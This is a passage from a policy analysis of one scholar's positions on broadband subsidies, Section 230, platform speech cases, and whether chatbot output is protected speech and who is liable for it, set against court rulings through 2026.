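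*Artificial Scarcity* (2015), a policy paper from the Washington think tank New America, added that data caps make informed choices harder and reduce the use of new online services. In October 2024 the FCC asked for public comment on whether caps harm competition or access. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) opposed federal limits on much the same grounds as Lyons, and noted that some advocates wanted the FCC to regulate caps under Title II. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the FCC could not regulate broadband under Title II.

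### Subsidies for people and places

Usage-based pricing can lower the price of a basic plan, but some households still won't be able to afford it, and some places will be too expensive to serve. Lyons supports universal service, the federal programs meant to fill these gaps, but he argues that the money often goes to people who would be online anyway.

The program Lyons criticizes most is Lifeline, which gives poor households $9.25 a month toward phone or internet service. The FCC began it as a telephone subsidy in the 1980s and decided in 2016 to extend it to broadband. In *Lifeline Needs Revolutionary, Not Evolutionary, Change*, Lyons (2016) objected that the agency planned to spend $2.25 billion a year without proof that the existing subsidy worked. In a commentary summarized in the Benton Institute's *To narrow the digital divide, the FCC should not simply extend Lifeline*, he wrote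 that the government could give $9 a month to 13 million households or, for the same money, $45 a month to 2.6 million. Nobody had studied which option would bring more people online.

Lyons set out his alternative in commentaries, in a 2018 *UC Davis Law Review* article, *Narrowing the Digital Divide*, and in Senate testimony in May 2023, where he told the committee that he had grown up in the kind of family Lifeline is meant to serve. Under his plan, the FCC would first survey poor households without broadband to find out why they lack it. It would then target the subsidy at such households and pay it as a voucher they could spend with any provider. He argued in *Why we need a market-driven, consumer-focused revamp of the Lifeline program* that vouchers would make providers compete for these customers. He also wanted help with the cost of a computer and with digital skills, since a monthly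 discount doesn't help someone who has no device.

The evidence for larger, targeted payments is suggestive. In *Assessing the State of the Universal Service Fund*, Lyons (2023) cited FCC trials from 2012 to 2014 that attracted only about a tenth of the 74,000 participants the agency had expected. Households responded best when the service was free or nearly free. He admitted that the trials were small, flawed and old. He also cited a survey in which 57 percent of families earning under $30,000 already had home broadband, which suggests that a subsidy for all such families would go largely to existing subscribers.

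Targeting has a drawback that he did not discuss in the testimony. A poor family without broadband would get a voucher, but a similar family that gives up other things to pay for it would get nothing. If families learned of this rule, some might cancel their service to qualify.

Lyons had a more favorable view of the program that pays companies to build networks in rural areas that are expensive to serve. The FCC had begun to award this money by reverse auction, in which the company that asks for the smallest subsidy wins. In one auction, the winning bids totaled $1.5 billion for areas that the agency had expected to cost $5 billion. He also praised the FCC for letting satellite and wireless companies bid against those that lay cable.

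The same issue arose in the much larger grant program that Congress created in 2021 to distribute about $42 billion through the states. Its original rules favored fiber-optic cable. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped that preference, which brought the program closer to the approach Lyons had recommended to the Senate. In February 2026 Lyons spoke with Arielle Roth, who heads the Commerce Department agency that runs the grants and manages the federal government's use of radio spectrum.

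### Who pays for universal service

The older programs are funded by a charge on interstate and international telephone revenue, and companies usually pass the charge on to customers. As that revenue shrank, the rate rose from 3 percent in 1998 to 29 percent by the time of the 2023 hearing. Lyons called for Congress to fund universal service from general taxes instead. He argued that a new charge on broadband would discourage the service the programs exist to promote, and that annual appropriations would make Congress look at the results.

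A constitutional challenge might have forced that change. Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had handed its taxing power to the FCC, which had then passed it to the private company that calculates the charge. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the statute sufficiently guides and limits what the FCC may collect, and that the private company only advises the agency. The ruling left the choice between the charge and general taxation to Congress.

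The Affordable Connectivity Program shows the risk in Lyons's preferred method. It gave poor households $30 a month for broadband and relied on a one-time appropriation. Lyons considered it a clear improvement on Lifeline and told the Senate that it deserved more money while Congress designed a replacement. Congress provided neither, and the program ended in June 2024.

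## Section 230, social media and generative AI

Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, protects Facebook, YouTube and many smaller sites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Lyons defended the statute before Congress in 2021 and has since written about the free speech questions that social media and chatbots raise.

### How Section 230 works

In *Hearing on “Holding Big Tech Accountable”* (2021), House Energy and Commerce Committee staff traced Section 230 to a 1995 New York case. A user of Prodigy, an early online service, had accused the investment firm Stratton Oakmont of crimes. The court reasoned that Prodigy was exposed to liability as a publisher because it exercised editorial control by deleting offensive messages from its bulletin boards. A service could therefore lower its legal risk by not moderating at all, a problem lawyers call the moderator's dilemma.

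Congress responded with a 26-word sentence that bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a Facebook user falsely accuses a neighbor of theft, the neighbor can sue the user but not Facebook. The neighbor could sue Facebook if its own staff had written the accusation.

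A second provision protects services that remove material they consider objectionable, if they act in good faith. Neither provision blocks federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for some claims about prostitution and sex trafficking.

The words "in part" mean that a site and its user can both be responsible for the same content. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Roommates.com, which required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to steer searches. The court held that a site helps to develop content when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Sites that only offer "neutral tools" keep their protection, and courts have usually treated recommendation algorithms as neutral tools.

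### The testimony of December 2021

On December 1, 2021, Lyons testified before the House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, which was considering four bills that would have narrowed Section 230.

| Bill | Where a service would lose protection | Lyons's written response |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act (H.R. 2154) | Its algorithm amplified content at issue in certain civil rights or terrorism cases, unless users could easily understand how the algorithm worked | Opposed |
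| Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act (H.R. 5596) | It knowingly or recklessly used a personalized algorithm to recommend content that contributed to physical or severe emotional injury | Opposed, with the most detail |
| Civil Rights Modernization Act (H.R. 3184) | Its targeted advertising violated civil rights laws | No separate comment |
| SAFE TECH Act (H.R. 3421) | Paid advertisements, and claims such as stalking, antitrust violations and wrongful death | No separate comment |

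In his written statement *Assessing Proposed Reforms to the Twenty-Six Words that Created the Internet* (2021), Lyons argued that regulating algorithms could do more harm than good. He reasoned that the internet had made information almost free to obtain, so the main difficulty for users was now finding what they wanted, which personalized algorithms made easier. If platforms could lose their legal protection by recommending content, he argued, they would recommend less, and feeds would come to resemble television in the days of three national networks, when programs had to be bland enough not to alienate anyone.

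He also objected to the wording of H.R. 5596, which covered almost any automated ranking that used "information specific to an individual". He compared it to the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against automated dialing. Lawyers stretched its vague definitions to cover new technology, and cases rose from 351 in 2010 to 4,638 in 2016. The comparison is imperfect because the 1991 law lets people collect at least $500 for each unlawful call without proving a loss, which rewards mass lawsuits, whereas H.R. 5596 would only have removed a defense.

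His best evidence was the 2018 amendment on sex trafficking. Federal prosecutors had used its new criminal provision only once by March 2021. Yet a study that Lyons cited found that the mere threat of liability had chilled speech, put sex workers in more danger and made trafficking victims harder for police to find. In the statement, Lyons endorsed none of the four bills and proposed no reform of his own.

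Subcommittee chairman Mike Doyle gave the strongest reason for reform in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2021). In August 2015 Wesley Greer, who had been recovering from addiction, went to a website looking for heroin. Its algorithms steered him to a dealer whom the police had investigated several times over his activity on the site. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee staff, the site emailed Greer when the dealer answered his question, and he died after taking heroin laced with fentanyl. His mother sued, but in 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims because the recommendations and emails were neutral tools. Courts usually decide whether Section 230 applies before plaintiffs can demand a company's internal records, so she could not use the lawsuit to find out what the site's owner knew.

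The benefits Lyons described don't answer this case, because a feed can be useful to most people while the company ignores a danger it knows about. H.R. 5596 applied only to knowing or reckless conduct, and it exempted platforms with fewer than five million monthly users. Lyons mentioned neither limit, and the exemption weakens his warning that litigation would hurt startups most. His point about vague wording is stronger, because a company with hundreds of millions of users knows that some recommendations will lead to harm, and a court might call that reckless.

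Republicans on the committee had a different objection. Cathy McMorris Rodgers called H.R. 5596 "a thinly veiled attempt to pressure companies to censor more speech", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. None of the four bills became law.

In April 2025 AEI published Lyons's post *Bastiat and What is Not Seen in Tech Policy*. Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist, argued that judging a policy requires counting its unnoticed losses as well as its visible gains. The 2021 testimony has the same structure. An injury that follows from a recommendation is visible, unlike the loss of a service that a startup never launched for fear of lawsuits. That is a fair reason for caution, although unseen losses are hard to measure, and Greer's death was one of the harms of the existing law.

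### Social media, TikTok and television

Those bills would have pushed platforms to recommend less. A 2021 Texas law instead barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Its supporters argued that social media companies are common carriers, like telephone companies. The Fifth Circuit upheld the law in 2022, but the Eleventh Circuit blocked most of a similar Florida law.

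In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both decisions because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. The majority still said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show in a feed and in what order, and that Texas could not override those choices to get a different mix of views.

Lyons's earlier work gives the Texas theory little support. A platform that removes posts it dislikes does not serve everyone indiscriminately. The test he used in 2010 could still cover a company with market power, but he told Congress in 2021 that newcomers had repeatedly displaced dominant services such as MySpace. In 2026 he predicted that courts would probably strike down laws requiring chatbots to be neutral between viewpoints, a requirement similar to what Texas demanded of social media.

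*Moody* also created a risk for platforms. If a feed is the platform's own expression, plaintiffs can argue that Section 230 doesn't cover it, because the statute protects platforms only for information that someone else provides. The Third Circuit accepted this argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a suit over the death of a ten-year-old girl after TikTok recommended videos of a choking challenge to her. The Ninth Circuit has stayed closer to the position Lyons defended. In April 2026 it held that Section 230 blocked claims that Facebook's algorithms contributed to attacks on Rohingya villages in Myanmar, as Curley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Finds Section 230 Blocks Meta Genocide Claims*.

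Lyons wrote about TikTok at several stages of its legal troubles. Boston College Law School lists his post on the 2023 decision that blocked Montana's statewide ban and his 2024 *Time* article on the House bill to force a sale. The resulting federal law required TikTok's Chinese owner to give up its US operations or lose access to the American market. One of the government's reasons was that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw. Lyons argued that this concern with content was enough to make the law unconstitutional, but after an appeals court heard the case in 2024, he expected the company to struggle to win.

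The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. It relied on a separate purpose, keeping Americans' personal data from a foreign adversary, and concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. Lyons has since correctly stressed that the Court did not endorse the manipulation argument, but the decision still rejected his conclusion that the government's interest in content made the law unconstitutional.

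Television stations are more exposed to government pressure than websites because they need FCC licenses. In September 2025 ABC suspended Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show after FCC Chairman Brendan Carr threatened action over Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. ABC brought the show back within a week, before any court had considered Carr's threat. Lyons discussed the suspension on NBC's Boston station and in a broadcasting trade publication. *The Washington Post* also quoted him on the FCC's "news distortion" policy, which lets the agency investigate broadcasters for deliberately slanting the news. When Boston College Law School listed that article, it described the policy in its own words as "speech-chilling."

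### Chatbot output as speech

In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (March 18, 2026), Lyons argued that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. The Supreme Court has set a low threshold for First Amendment protection, which covers video games and wordless acts such as wearing an armband in protest, and lower courts have extended it to computer code. Lyons thought it would be strange to exclude words that answer a person's question. He called the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest" because courts protect corporate and anonymous speech without identifying an individual author.

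The second part of his argument concerns the reader. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. Lyons reasoned that a patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis, or a tenant who asks about her rights, has a similar interest in getting an answer without government interference.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argued that AI output is not speech because the models have no intentions, and that users cannot have a free speech right to receive something that isn't speech. Lyons's precedents don't fully refute this argument, because people wrote the video game dialogue and the mailed propaganda in those cases, whereas a chatbot can produce a sentence that no person has ever written or read.

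In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relied on *Moody* to argue that AI output has a human source, because AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and limit what a model will produce. Lyons also mentioned these choices but didn't think the argument depended on them.

The case Lyons discussed most was Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 the trial judge was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled without a clear answer from the courts.

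### Which AI laws and lawsuits would survive

Lyons addressed the practical consequences eight days later in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026). The First Amendment doesn't protect defamation, true threats or obscenity, so he would let people sue over a chatbot's false and harmful statements. He left open who counts as the speaker and whether that party is legally at fault, questions that can decide a case. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel suit over a false statement that ChatGPT had given a journalist. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

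For speech that the First Amendment protects, Lyons sorted AI laws by what they target. A law aimed at a chatbot's message must pass strict scrutiny, so the government needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive means. He expected most such laws to fail, including bans on messages that encourage self-harm or anorexia. Laws on data collection, disclosure and age verification would more often face intermediate scrutiny, which a carefully drafted law can survive.

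The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* supports Lyons's view on age checks. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. Disclosure laws may be harder to defend than he suggested. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech, because those parts compelled the companies to speak on controversial subjects. Lyons's post covers types of regulation but does not assess any particular state's AI statute or address whether Congress should preempt state AI laws.

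Lyons's most contestable claim is that courts should apply strict scrutiny to Garcia's suit, however her lawyers label it. They framed it as a case about defective design, such as missing safeguards for minors, but Lyons argued that the alleged harm "flows entirely from what the chatbot said". He relied on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), which protected protesters who picketed a soldier's funeral with anti-gay signs.

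An older case also supports his position. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* discusses *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which readers fell ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit worried that liability for physical injuries would deter authors from sharing ideas.

But *Snyder* depended on the protesters addressing public issues in a public place, whereas a troubled teenager's conversation with a chatbot is private and doesn't address public issues. A court can also ask whether a company should have verified a child's age or limited hours of use without judging the chatbot's output. Lyons treats age verification as potentially content-neutral when a legislature requires it, but he doesn't explain why a negligence claim over a failure to verify age should always face the stricter test.

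Lyons favors less constitutional protection for AI-generated child sexual abuse images. He has argued that, because of AI, the Supreme Court should reconsider the doctrine protecting computer-generated images that are not obscene. When federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man in 2024 with making and distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse images, Lyons called the case "long overdue". In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled in the same prosecution that the First Amendment protects home possession of AI-generated images that don't depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026). Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that the court relied on precedent about keeping obscene material at home. The change Lyons wants concerns images that are not obscene, so it might not affect that result.

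### Copyright and the user's responsibility

In April 2026 Lyons welcomed a Supreme Court decision that overturned a $1 billion judgment against the broadband provider Cox. Music companies had sued Cox over piracy by its customers. The Court held that a company is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it induces the infringement or tailors its service for that purpose.

In *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* (2026), Lyons wrote that under the Supreme Court's Cox ruling, an AI developer is unlikely to be liable when a user asks its image generator for a picture of a copyrighted character, unless it designed or marketed the system for infringement. He thought the ruling probably doesn't affect lawsuits over the copyrighted works that companies used to train their models. The legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights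 group, also expects the ruling to shape AI copyright cases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Reshapes Copyright Fight* (2026).

Lyons concluded more broadly from the case that the law should support "permissionless innovation" and place primary responsibility on users who break the law. This is the closest he comes in the three posts to a general position on new AI regulation. The principle works well for the copyright example, where the user chose to copy the character. It gives less guidance when a chatbot accuses a stranger of an invented crime, or when the user is the person harmed.

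### Whether Section 230 covers chatbots

None of Lyons's three posts takes a position on whether Section 230 protects AI companies from suits over chatbot output. The answer depends on who provides the content. If a user asks a chatbot whether a local dentist has a criminal record and the chatbot invents a fraud conviction, the company would struggle to show that the false statement came from someone else, because the user supplied no accusation. If the user had pasted in a news article containing the accusation and asked for a summary, the company would have a much better defense.

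Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, has said that it doesn't protect AI chatbots (Marketplace, *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*). Wyden also opposed extending the protection to them (Brown Political Review, *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*). The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge agreed in *Sorry Sydney*, adding that a liability shield would leave the public to bear the consequences of errors by a barely tested technology.

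The internet lawyer Jess Miers disagreed in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She was responding to Perault (2023), who argued in *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT* that a chatbot helps to create what it produces. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* also favored protection, on the ground that a person writes the prompt and decides whether to spread the result. That reasoning fits a user who deliberately gets a chatbot to produce a libel and then publishes it, but it is weak in the dentist's case, where the user neither requested the lie nor knew it was false.

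Lyons's free speech argument could make a Section 230 defense harder. He listed developers among the people who shape a chatbot's output, through their choices about training material, design and guardrails. A plaintiff could quote this to argue that the developer is responsible "in part" for the content. Both protections can still apply, because Lyons bases much of his First Amendment case on the listener's rights. But a company that claims the output as its own expression will find it difficult to attribute that output to someone else.

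The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 10, 2026, concerned social media companies and did not settle the question. The companies faced some 2,400 lawsuits over allegedly addictive design, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). Meta and TikTok had tried to appeal before trial after a district judge refused to dismiss claims against them on Section 230 grounds. The appeals court held that it had no jurisdiction yet because the statute "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026).

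District judges can still dismiss such cases at the start, but a company that loses the argument there must now usually defend the whole case before it can appeal. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warned that the added expense would affect small services as well as Meta. Lyons raised the same concern about litigation costs in 2021, and it applies more strongly here than it did to H.R. 5596 because the ruling does not exempt small platforms.

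AI companies now face similar suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August. Under the approach Lyons set out in March, the free speech defense to each claim would depend on whether the alleged harm came from ChatGPT's words or from something else OpenAI did, such as how it collected children's data.
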